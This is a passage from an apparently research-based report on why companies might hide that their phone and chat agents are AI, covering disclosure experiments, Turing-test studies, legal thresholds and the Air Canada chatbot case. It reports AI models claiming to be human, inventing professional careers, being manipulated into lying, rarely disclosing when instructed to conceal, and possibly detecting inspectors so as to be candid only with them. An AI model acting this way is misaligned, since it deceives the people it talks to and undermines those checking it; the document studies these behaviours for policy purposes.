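Whether a rule about "prerecorded" messages applies depends on how a company produced the words. Conversational software is now easy to rent, and the listener can't see how it works. This is close to the situation in New York, so we should expect companies to switch readily from recordings to conversational software. Whether the switch is a real improvement depends on what was wrong with recordings.

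A duty to disclose that an agent is AI is more like the drinks levy. The harm is that customers don't know they are dealing with software, and a clear statement directly reduces it. Adding one is technically trivial, although it may reduce sales. Anyone can check a website, but checking a phone campaign requires a recording or receiving a call from the company.

Laws based on whether a reasonable person would be misled measure something even closer to the harm, but it is harder to observe than sugar. Companies could also design agents to fall just below the legal threshold, as with the 4.9-gram drink. Suppose a court decided that an agent was misleading only if it fooled more than half of its customers. A company could make its agent slightly more mechanical so that it fooled only 45%. With 100,000 customers, 45,000 would still believe they were talking to a person, and the company would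 not have to tell them the agent was an AI.

Researchers could measure responses to the "substantially all" threshold in California's SB 1001 the same way they measure responses to weight thresholds. If a court interpreted the phrase as at least 90% automated messages, company records might show many accounts on which employees wrote just over 10% of the messages. This cluster would be strong evidence that companies were adjusting accounts to qualify for the exemption, especially if it moved when a court chose a different percentage. It would not show that the agents had become more humanlike.

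### Why cars and drinks are only a partial guide

Researchers could study cars and drinks because they had nearly complete lists of products, with a number for each, such as a drink's sugar content. No public list covers the AI agents that companies use, and no agreed scale measures how human they seem. A company can also change an agent overnight, run several versions at once, or give it a different manner for each customer. How human an agent seems also depends on the user, so it may fool one person and not another.

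The thresholds for AI agents are also less certain than the 5-gram threshold for drinks, because it is harder to tell when a voice stops being "artificial" or when a reasonable person would be misled. Companies may stay well clear of the threshold out of caution, or ignore it. In either case researchers would see no peak near it, even if the law had affected behavior.

The size of the response doesn't carry over to AI agents either. British drinks companies owed the levy on every taxable liter, so they could calculate exactly what a new recipe would save. A company that makes unlawful AI calls pays only when someone brings a successful claim, which in the earlier example happened on as few as 0.02% of calls. The company may also earn more from an agent that seems human, whereas a drinks company that cuts sugar risks losing customers who liked the old taste. The commercial reward for seeming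 human could be larger than the legal one, so finding many humanlike products just outside a legal definition would not be enough to show which reward led companies to make them.

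## Experiments: what a company loses by disclosing that its agent is AI

The sales effect is the commercial gain from being taken for a person. To measure it, researchers need two groups of customers who deal with the same agent, and they tell only one group that it is AI. The difference in purchases between the groups is the disclosure penalty, which equals the sales effect.

Many experiments instead compare an AI agent with human workers. That comparison helps a company decide whether to replace its staff, but it doesn't measure the disclosure penalty, because an agent that outsells the staff might sell even more if customers thought it was human.

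### Random disclosure

The most quoted figure comes from sales calls about loans. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to get a highly structured call from a chatbot or a human worker. The chatbot disclosed that it was a chatbot at the start of some calls, later in others, and never in the rest, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a release from INFORMS, the society that published the research.

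The undisclosed chatbot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that they were dealing with a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%, to roughly the level of inexperienced workers.

Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and ended the call sooner. They also thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the software was the same. The negative effect of disclosure was smaller among customers who had used AI before, and when the chatbot disclosed late. Late disclosure lets customers judge the offer before they learn that the caller is AI, but it informs them less. The EU's guidelines and the FCC's unfinished rule both favor disclosure at the start.

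The loan calls may be close to the worst case for disclosure. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, describe the offer as an attractive loan renewal that customers answered within a minute. A customer deciding that quickly has little to go on except who is calling, and the agent has hardly any time to prove itself.

More time may not be enough, though. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player in this game gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. About half played with a person and half with a bot. The researchers lied to roughly half of each group about which kind of partner they had, to separate the effect of the label from the effect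 of the partner's behavior.

The bots were better than people at keeping players cooperative, but only when the players believed the bots were human. Disclosure lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which eliminated the advantage. The label made no clear difference in the first round, but from the second round on it reduced cooperation whatever the player's partner had just done, and the effect persisted. The researchers told another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot as a human, but this had no effect.

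Part of the loss may have come from the bots' programming. The algorithm lowered its expectations when people betrayed it, and then did less to reach a cooperative arrangement. A sales agent that learns from curt customers could likewise give up on them sooner.

A later experiment measured several outcomes and found that disclosure worsened only one of them. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan worked with a Chinese platform whose chatbot calls truck drivers to offer them loads. They randomly assigned 11,000 drivers to different versions of the call. Some versions disclosed that the caller was AI, and some added filler words and interjections such as "um" and "well".

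The approximate rates below combine the baseline and the estimated effects in Xu and colleagues' *Online Appendix*.

| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers interested in the load |
|---|---|---|
| Plain voice, undisclosed | 85% | 35% |
| Plain voice, disclosed | 74% | 36% |
| Filler words and interjections, undisclosed | 92% | 49% |
| Filler words and interjections, disclosed | 87% | 50% |

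Disclosure drove away about one driver in nine but left interest in the loads unchanged. The estimate is precise enough that a fall in interest of more than two or three points is unlikely. Most of the drivers who dropped out may not have wanted the load anyway. The disclosure was also weak. In a sample call, the chatbot introduced itself as "an AI customer service" and then, in its next turn, as "the dispatcher", so some drivers may not have realized they were talking to an AI.

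The filler words raised interest by about 14 points whether or not the chatbot disclosed that it was AI, so the company benefited from a humanlike manner without anyone having to mistake the chatbot for a person. The platform later adopted the humanlike features. Among 572 drivers the chatbot called both before and after the change, response rose by about 7 points and interest by about 12, but there was no comparison group, so other causes are possible.

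### A label that is not news

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides much newer evidence, from political persuasion. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, stating that the content was AI-generated. The rest saw the same label and the bot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade them.

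Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 in the unlabeled group and by 13.1 points in the group that saw only the label. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction between these two groups. Support rose by only 6.3 points among people who saw the instructions, who also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign.

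The most likely reason the label had no effect is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98–99% said they had talked to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the unlabeled group remembered a label that had never appeared. The experiment therefore can't show what a company would lose by disclosing that its agent is AI if its customers believed they were talking to a person.

An experiment by Boissin and colleagues, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite, comes closer. It found that conversations persuaded people about equally whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a human. But the conversations were about conspiracy beliefs, where good evidence is just as good from a machine, whereas someone buying a loan over the telephone also has to trust the caller.

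The instructions reduced persuasion because they revealed a purpose that people had not fully recognized. Shoppers already know that a furniture store's chat agent is there to sell furniture, so stating the sales motive would probably make the agent only slightly less persuasive. Stating it could reduce persuasion much more if the agent had posed as a neutral adviser.

These results suggest breaking the penalty into two parts:

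sales lost by disclosing = (share of customers who would take the agent for a person) × (fall in sales among them once they know)

Disclosing that an agent is AI loses a company business only from customers who dislike dealing with machines and would otherwise have taken the agent for a person. In the loan calls, nearly every customer may have taken an undisclosed agent for a person, so the company's loss from disclosure may have reflected almost the full effect of their dislike.

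### Disclosed AI against human workers

Some recent field experiments compare people with AI agents that disclose that they are AI. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), the largest on job interviews, covers about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The hiring firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The agent disclosed at the beginning that it was AI, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

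Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by people. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 17% more likely to be hired and still employed a month later. Recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The transcripts suggest that it drew out more of the information recruiters wanted.

About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they were unwilling to talk to a machine. These departures are the observable part of the loss from disclosure, although some of these applicants would probably have recognized an undisclosed AI and left too. Applicants also have a stronger reason to stay on the line than strangers who get a sales call, because they want the job.

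The closest comparison in sales is *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), which reports an experiment on an AI agent sold by the author's own firm. The experiment ran from May to September 2026 on 20 websites that already had staffed live chat. Visitors saw either the human chat or the agent, which opened by calling itself an AI shopping assistant. Of the visitors who engaged with the AI, 11.26% bought, booked or became a qualified sales lead, compared with 11.20% for the human staff. The margin of error runs from 5% worse than staff to 6% better.

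No independent statistician reviewed these results, and many of the sites came from Tannenbaum's own client network. The two chat windows also looked different, so different kinds of visitors may have opened them. Even if the figures are right, they don't measure the effect of disclosure, because the experiment didn't include a version of the agent that didn't disclose it was AI. Such a version might have sold the same amount or a good deal more.

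The reported costs show why companies might not go back to human staff even if disclosure cost them many sales. Each conversation cost $3.40 with a person and 6 cents with the AI. Suppose every conversion earns $50, an invented figure. Per 100 conversations, the staff would bring in $560 and cost $340, leaving $220, while the disclosed AI would leave about $557. The AI's sales would have to fall by 60% before the company earned more with human staff. So a company that stood to lose, say, 40% of sales by disclosing would keep the AI and be tempted to hide that it is AI.

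AI did much worse at collecting debts. Choi and colleagues studied a Chinese online lender that used AI and human callers between 2021 and 2023. The lender randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI callers for the first few days before people took over, and others to human callers from the start. After five days, the AI group had repaid less, by 12% of the overdue payment. The gap shrank to 0.8% by day 30 but had barely narrowed further a year later. Borrowers first called by AI were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 monthly payments.

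The lender did not vary disclosure, but the AI's voice was "easily recognized as not human", so most borrowers presumably knew they were talking to an AI. Borrowers were no quicker to hang up on it in the first ten seconds than on a human caller, but they were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay, and more likely to break the promises they did make. The AI also followed a script and sorted whatever borrowers said into seven categories, which must explain some of the gap.

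Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not feel bound by a promise to a machine. If so, better software would not remove this part of the penalty, and hiding that the agent is AI would be especially valuable in work that depends on people feeling obligated.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with debate champions, professional canvassers and other persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. The AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children. This comparison doesn't separate the AI's skill from any effect of what donors believed about who was writing.

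The AI won by giving people more information, faster. When the researchers held it to human typing speed and message lengths, coached experts could tie with it. Slowing a chat agent down to make it look like a person typing therefore makes it less persuasive. The furniture chain might lose more sales than it gains by showing three moving dots in its chat window. The tradeoff is smaller for a voice agent, since nobody can listen to speech at several times the normal speed.

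Experiments that compare having an AI agent with having none are even less informative about the effect of hiding that an agent is AI. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, found that a chatbot that answered customers' questions before purchase raised an online retailer's sales by 16.3% compared with offering no live help.

### When people would rather talk to a machine

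Some people may respond better when they know the other party is AI. Given the choice, 78% of applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's study picked the AI interviewer, and those with lower test scores were more likely to pick it. Reports of gender discrimination were also less common after AI interviews (3.30%) than after human ones (5.98%). Applicants who expect a recruiter to look down on them, or who have met prejudice before, have reason to be glad that the interviewer is software, and a company that hid this would lose that benefit.

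Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to criticize a product to a bot because nobody has to save face. Similarly, in the debt research, Choi and colleagues cite experiments in which people found it less unpleasant to do something wrong in front of a machine than in front of a person. The detachment that makes it easy to break a promise to a machine could also make it easier to admit to one that you drink too much or can't pay the rent.

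None of the experiments above randomized disclosure on an embarrassing subject, so the size of this benefit is unknown. There is some evidence from advertising. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads*, which used a field experiment on social media and a survey, found that consumers responded better when they knew ChatGPT had helped write the advertisement. But readers of an advertisement aren't confiding in anyone, and they don't have to trust the writer to answer their questions.

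### Is the penalty shrinking?

The randomized results don't form a trend. Disclosure cut loan purchases by 80%, cut cooperation in a game by ten points, drove away some truck drivers without reducing interest, and had no effect on political persuasion. The experiments took place in different countries and measured different things, and in the most recent one, people already knew what was disclosed. None repeats the loan calls with a current voice agent.

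There are still good reasons to expect customers to react less strongly than in 2019. On the loan calls, disclosure did less harm among people who had used AI before, and far more people have used it now. Customers on those calls also rated the chatbot lower because it seemed to know too little, which is harder to believe of an agent that answers every question well. The interview and website experiments are consistent with this, since disclosed agents matched or beat human workers in both.

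Companies may also find ways to make the disclosure less off-putting. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a trial in which an AI would phone 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Half would hear an extra sentence explaining why an AI is calling, for example that it can offer an earlier appointment. The registration lists no results yet.

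But better agents also fool more people, which pushes the penalty up. Suppose 100 customers would buy from a person. A mediocre agent fools 10 of them, and customers who know they are dealing with AI buy half as often. The agent makes 55 sales without disclosure and 50 with it, so the company loses five sales by disclosing. A much better agent fools 90 of the 100, and customers who know buy only 10% less often. It makes 99 sales without disclosure and 90 with it, a loss of nine. The company loses more by disclosing the better agent, even though customers mind AI much less.

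The penalty is probably far below 80% today for agents that customers approach themselves, such as website chat windows, where many people assume they are dealing with software. This is much less certain for unexpected telephone calls, which are the calls the robocall rules cover. People still tend to assume that a natural voice belongs to a person, and the caller has only seconds to win them over.

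### What a smaller penalty does to the incentive to hide

In the earlier example of a disclosure law, disclosure halved sales. The table shows the results when disclosure reduces sales by other amounts. The sales rate without disclosure is still 2%, and the company still earns $50 on each sale and pays $500 on each claim.

| Sales lost by disclosing | Gain from hiding, per call | Claim share at which hiding stops paying |
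|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 cents | 0.16% |
| 50% | 50 cents | 0.10% |
| 10% | 10 cents | 0.02% |
| 2% | 2 cents | 0.004% |

With a good disguise, the company in that example paid claims on 0.02% of its calls. At a disclosure penalty of 10%, it would earn no more by hiding the AI than by obeying the law, and at 2% it would lose money by hiding it. A disclosure law with the same damages and weak enforcement will therefore deter more companies if customers become less bothered by AI.

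A smaller disclosure penalty also makes it riskier for a company to hide that its agent is AI. Suppose customers who later learn the truth cancel, and the company loses everything it would have earned from them. Hiding is then more profitable than disclosing only if the share of buyers who find out is smaller than the penalty. With an 80% penalty, the company still comes out ahead if almost four in five buyers find out, but with a 10% penalty it does worse than if it had disclosed once more than one in ten do.

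It is unclear how many customers would cancel. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants turned against the campaign when they saw the bot's instructions, but they saw them before the conversation, so they never experienced having been deceived. The Chinese borrowers were still paying a little less reliably a year after a few days of AI calls, but they probably recognized from the start that the caller was a machine.

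Even if disclosure did not reduce sales, a company that calls people without the consent the TCPA requires would still have a reason not to disclose that its agent is AI, because of the proof effect.

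## Observation: whether deployed agents pass as human

A company gains nothing by hiding that its agent is AI if customers can tell anyway or if the agent discloses it when asked. Researchers have tested both possibilities, though mostly with agents they set up themselves rather than agents that companies had deployed.

### Text conversations

Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 rounds of a five-minute guessing game for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. In each round, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time, then chose which one was the person. The table shows how often judges picked the program. A program that judges couldn't tell from a person would be picked 50% of the time.

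| Model | Short instruction to seem human | Same instruction plus a detailed persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | 38% | 56% |

The persona was an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, usually answers in fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a period. Giving GPT-4.5 this persona doubled its success rate. Deployers can therefore partly choose whether an agent passes as human, and changing this can take no more than a page of instructions. The experiment doesn't show how often a model passes when nobody wants it to, because even the short instruction told the model to convince the judge that it was human.

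Settings that help an agent pass as human in a test could lose customers for a business. A furniture chain could hardly use this persona, because a shopper who asks about delivery wants more than five words. The researchers also delayed each message by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing, so a 100-character answer would have taken about half a minute.

The deployer may not have to write the persona. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the rules of a similar game in Finnish and had it write its own instructions. Judges identified the person correctly in 17 of 36 games, chose wrongly in 16 and were too unsure for their answer to count in the other three. With so few games, the results can't rule out that judges had a modest ability to tell the person from the model. Judges did worst when they relied on grammar and slang, because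 they took informal Finnish as a sign of a human writer.

Judges in these games know that one of the two is a machine and are trying to identify it, while a customer asking about a late sofa delivery isn't looking for a machine. But the setting can also reveal that an agent is an AI. In the British experiment on political persuasion, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no conversation in which the chatbot called itself an AI unprompted, yet nearly all participants knew it was one.

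Customer service falls between these situations. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, surveyed 503 people in Britain. Almost 63% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, most often in customer service. Some of them may have been dealing with a human employee.

### Voices

Listeners already have trouble telling that a voice is synthetic in short recordings. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played clips to 300 listeners, who judged 39% of the cloned voices to be real, compared with 67% of the real ones. Longer clips were easier to classify.

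*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 listeners could tell human from AI voices in the opening seconds of imitation scam calls. They were right only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Many treated pauses and filler words as signs of a person, but the researchers had written the same "uh" and "um" into both versions. Only two people recorded the human clips, and reading an "um" from a script may have made them sound artificial. Practice may not help much, since brief training did not improve listeners' accuracy in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*.

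These tests are weak evidence of whether software can pass as human for a whole telephone call. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) points out that listening tests almost always use short sentences played in isolation. On a sales call, the software also has to wait its turn, handle interruptions and respond to what the other person says.

Voice systems were much worse at passing as human in 2025. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers talking to nine systems for 20 to 60 seconds each. People who heard the recordings took the systems for human only 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 70% to 87% for real people. The systems followed the conversation well, but their rhythm was too regular, and they lacked fillers and breathing sounds. The researchers had evened out the pauses between speakers, and the original delays might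 have made the machines easier to spot. They collected the judgments by September 2025, and the tested systems are now several generations old.

Live conversation seemed even more revealing in a video experiment. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026), 200 people talked to animated agents instructed to present themselves as human. Afterward, 80.5% said they had realized within ten seconds that they were talking to an AI, and only 1% said they never had. But the researchers asked how long it took them to realize, which told them the agent was an AI and may have led people to exaggerate. Many of the clues, such as unnatural movement, were visual and would be absent from a telephone call. The agents also took an average of 3.8 seconds to reply, whereas people usually take about a quarter of a second.

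Reports from actual calls vary on how human AI agents seem. An Australian radio host took several minutes to realize that "Daniel", who had called about property sales, was an AI, according to ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026). Kim (2026) reported in the Korean outlet iNews24 that a recruiter in South Korea got a call from software that immediately introduced itself as a job applicant's AI assistant. The recruiter thought the voice sounded fairly human, but someone else who gets such calls said that the AI callers sound like recordings and lose track of the conversation.

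A good synthetic voice can pass as human for a few seconds, and some agents do so for minutes. No published test appears to have measured how often today's best agents pass on an ordinary sales call.

### What agents say when someone asks

Bland AI, a San Francisco company that sells telephone agents for sales and customer support, became the best-known example in 2024. In a video from that April, a man called the number on a company billboard that read "Still hiring humans?" and reached a lifelike voice that acknowledged being an AI agent. *WIRED* then tested the product and found that it could claim to be human without being told to lie, according to NDTV. GZERO Media's *What is “human-washing”?* describes another *WIRED* test, in which reporters manipulated the bot into lying about what it was while it played a medical note-taker.

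These tests showed that one product could lie, but not how often it did so in ordinary use. Three later audits measured how often AI models acknowledge being AI under different instructions.

Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, collected 19,200 answers from 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In some conversations the model played a professional, such as a neurosurgeon or financial adviser. Diep asked the models how they had acquired their expertise but did not directly ask whether they were AI. One model playing a neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

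*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) asked six text models whether they were human or AI, using 20 versions of the question and 7,000 trials per model, and also tested two of the models by voice. *RealityTest* then put questions that people had written or spoken themselves to 17 text models and six speech models, and graded more than 1.7 million replies.

| Audit | Models in this comparison | Disclosed with neutral instructions | Disclosed when given a role | Disclosed when told to hide it |
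|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diep | 16 text | Over 99% | 36% | Not tested |
| Gausen and colleagues | 6 text | Near 100% for most | Under 50% for most | Under 1.5% |
| *RealityTest* | Best 3 text and best 3 speech | 75–91% | 52–78% | 3–27% |

Across all the models in *RealityTest*, the rate of admitting to being an AI when asked directly ranged from 8% to 92% in text and from 10% to 57% in speech. In those trials the models had a role, such as bank customer service agent, but no instructions about disclosure. The wording of the question affected the result more than the choice of model. An official who asks an agent once whether it is a bot therefore learns little about what it tells customers.

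The audits tested models under researchers' instructions. A deployed agent may open with a recorded disclosure or use a filter that catches false claims. The companies may also have trained newer models to be more candid. Still, the results show that a deployer can't assume its agent will tell the truth just because the underlying model usually does.

### A persona leaves less evidence than a lie

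A company that gives its agent a name and a job may make it less candid without meaning to, which matters under California's SB 1001 because the law depends on intent. The instruction "Never say you are AI" is good evidence that a company meant to mislead people, while "You are Jane from customer service" could produce much of the same concealment and look innocent. A company worried about a lawsuit would therefore have a reason to prefer the persona, although none of the audits shows that any company has chosen one for this reason.

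A deployer can make a model much more candid about being an AI by adding one sentence to its instructions. When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly", disclosure by models playing a neurosurgeon rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%. A company that knew this and left the sentence out would find it harder to blame the model.

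Even a model that always answers honestly helps only customers who ask. For *RealityTest*, 784 people from 49 countries read or heard part of a conversation and said what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of their responses were direct questions. Others were personal questions, such as "Are you married?", or proposals for something software might not manage, such as a video call. More than a third included no attempt to find out. Direct questions were more common in customer service situations than in ones involving fraud.

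Most of these responses probably wouldn't be clear enough to trigger Utah's duty to disclose. The European guidelines fit people's behavior better, because they also cover customers who merely seem confused.

As a rough illustration, suppose that 31% of suspicious customers ask directly, and that an agent given a role discloses as often as the best models did. Between 16% and 24% of suspicious customers would learn the truth by asking. If the company told the agent to hide that it was AI, only 1% to 8% would. These shares could be higher, because an indirect question might also prompt an admission.

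### What developers and vendors promise

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should never deny being an AI when someone directly and sincerely asks, even if a deployer has given it a persona. In *RealityTest*, however, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI less than 5% of the time when the researchers told it never to do so.

That result doesn't prove that the model claimed to be human, because the benchmark also counts evasive answers as failures to disclose. An agent could obey a rule against denying that it is an AI and still reply, "I'm here to help with your order," which may be little better than a lie for a customer who wants to know whether the agent is human.

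According to VentureBeat, Bland answered its critics by saying that its platform was for controlled business settings, and its head of growth told *WIRED* that the company monitors and audits the system to prevent unethical uses. This relies on the vendor to catch misuse by its own paying customers, whereas Anthropic's rule is supposed to hold whatever the customer wants.

Gausen and colleagues want developers to build disclosure into the model so that a deployer can't switch it off. Developers could reward honest answers about identity during training, or add a filter that recognizes the question and corrects the reply. An ordinary instruction isn't enough, since disclosure stayed below 25% when the researchers told models always to disclose if asked and then told them to hide that they were AI. A deployer determined to hide that its agent is AI could still choose a model without this training,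 so the measure would work best on companies that use whatever their vendor supplies.

A company might also want its agent to be candid only with inspectors. *FEND* (2026) describes software that detects whether a person or another AI has answered an outgoing call, which could help an agent recognize automated inspectors. The paper warns that such detection does not justify a calling agent disclosing less.

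### Why companies want a human sound

Vendors mostly advertise cost and sales. In AIM Research's *AI Takes Over the Phones with Bland AI’s $16M Funding*, Bland's chief executive, Isaiah Granet, says that AI, unlike people, can work around the clock, handle millions of calls at once and match a company's exact preferences for voice and behavior, "at a fraction of the cost". He does not suggest that sounding human reduces legal risk, but plaintiffs can quote advertising, so his silence is only weak evidence that companies don't consider that benefit.

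AI Rudder, a Singapore company, gives a commercial reason for making an agent's conversational timing human. In November 2026 it launched CALL-E, which telephones businesses to run errands for its users, such as changing a restaurant booking. Its chief executive says that when an agent mistakes "mm-hmm" for an interruption, the restaurant host "knows she's talking to AI and hangs up", according to a press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone* (2026).

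This example helps separate commercial reasons for sounding human from legal ones. The TCPA's rule on artificial voices wouldn't apply to a call to a restaurant's business landline, but the vendor still has reason to make the agent sound human, because a call that ends early is useless to the customer.

Other humanlike features also have commercial explanations.

- Filler words can help sales even when an agent discloses that it is AI, as in the calls to truck drivers.
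- Breathing and background noise make a synthetic voice resemble an ordinary telephone call. Bhatti and colleagues added them where their commercial speech software allowed it.
- Typing delays help a text agent pass as human, but the main reason to add them is to keep customers from noticing the machine. This makes them stronger evidence of an intent to deceive than filler words are, although a company might also want to avoid overwhelming people with instant replies.

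An AI agent that poses as a licensed professional can bring a company business while weakening its legal position. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), some jurisdictions, including several US states, restrict therapy by AI without professional oversight and treat titles such as "AI therapist" as potentially misleading. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) argues that chatbots are already practicing law without a license and that authorities should act against it. The invented surgical career in Diep's audit would increase a deployer's liability, so the law can't explain the appeal of such claims.

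Companies sometimes have people do work that customers believe AI is doing. In *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, Koebler (2026) reported that call center workers made some of the calls in a test of Meta's AI agent. Koebler quotes a warning that coverage might suggest Meta's AI "is not good enough so they still need humans". If the workers spoke in their own voices, the FCC's rule on artificial voices would not apply, but nothing in the article suggests that Meta used people for that reason.

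### Separating the law from sales

None of these humanlike features can be traced to a legal rule. Each one appears where the law offers no reward, has an obvious commercial purpose, or both. The law could still add to the demand for them, because a voice that sells well may also attract fewer legal claims, and a company that welcomes both results has no need to record which one it wanted. Click-to-dial is clearer evidence of the law's influence, because the vendor removed a feature that buyers would normally want.

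To find out whether the law affects how human an AI agent seems, researchers would need to compare agents that have the same commercial purpose but face different legal duties. The best source would be one vendor's settings for many customers, including each agent's voice, opening line and instructions for what to say when someone asks whether it is human.

| Comparison | Legal difference | Result that would point to the law |
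|---|---|---|
| AI sales calls to cellphones and to business landlines | The TCPA requires consent only for the cellphone calls | More convincing and less candid agents on the cellphone calls |
| Callers with signed consent and callers without it | Only the callers without it risk claims for using an artificial voice | More hiding by callers without consent |
| Website agents in Utah and in a state with no disclosure law | In Utah, a customer's question triggers a duty to disclose | Agents in Utah that are harder to recognize |
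| Agents in Europe before and after August 2026 | The provider must now design the agent to disclose | More disclosure in Europe than elsewhere, with no change in the voice |

Comparing Europe with the United States would show whether a law can make companies disclose that their agents are AI, but not whether any law rewards agents for seeming human. Suppose the share of a vendor's agents that disclose this at the start rose from 30% to 80% in Europe and from 30% to 45% in the United States over the same months. The American rise would suggest that the European share might have risen 15 points without the new law, leaving about 35 points attributable to the law.

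The other comparisons must account for differences between customers. People who have signed a consent form already know the company, so an agent calling them has less need to pass as human. Researchers could reduce this problem by studying companies whose customers' consent became invalid for a technical reason, such as a court ruling against an old form. If such a company switched to a more convincing voice while calling the same people about the same product, the law would be the most likely cause.

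Outsiders could do part of this work without the vendor's help. *RealityTest* has published 573 direct text questions in five languages, which researchers could put to website agents from addresses in different states. They would have to ask each agent many times because the answer depends so much on the wording. The results would show how candid the agents are in each state but would not explain why.

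Company records could help show why a deployer chose a particular voice for its agent. If the deployer tested two voices and compared only sales, the law played no part in that choice. But its reports might also count complaints, legal threats and customers who asked whether they were talking to a bot. If the two voices sold equally well and the deployer picked the one with fewer of these, avoiding liability is a plausible motive. Plaintiffs could demand such records in discovery, but only if their lawsuit gets past the pleading stage.

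## Whether a humanlike agent shifts blame from its deployer

A customer misled by an AI agent can't collect anything from the agent, which has no money and cannot be sued. The attribution effect, in which blame or legal responsibility moves from the deployer to the agent, would therefore leave that customer with less or nothing. A deployer could benefit outside court, if customers got angry at the agent instead of the company, or in court, if judges excused the company for what its agent did. Air Canada sought to be excused this way in a dispute over a plane ticket.

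### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied in time, but the airline refused the refund. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

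Moffatt won *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The tribunal awarded $650.88 for the difference between the two fares, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". This wording is Rivers's summary of the airline's argument, but news reports later attributed it to the airline, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) quoted one of those reports.

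Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. On this reasoning, making an agent responsive does not shift blame from the company. Whether the chatbot passed as human was not at issue, since both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. Passing as human would hardly have helped the airline anyway, because companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers at work.

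*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a weak test of the attribution effect. An employee represented the airline and did not produce the contract terms its defense relied on. Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on companies' preprogrammed tools. Rivers also based liability on negligence, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would have had a better defense.

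### Where unpredictability could help a deployer

Some laws impose liability only on someone who had a particular state of mind. An American politician who sues for defamation must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. If an AI agent invents a criminal conviction for a senator, it may be that nobody at the company knew about the statement before it appeared, and the agent does not know or intend things in the ordinary human way.

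Blaming the agent helps a deployer less under the TCPA, because only the increase in damages from $500 to $1,500 a call depends on the deployer's state of mind. The argument could therefore save a deployer at most $1,000 a call.

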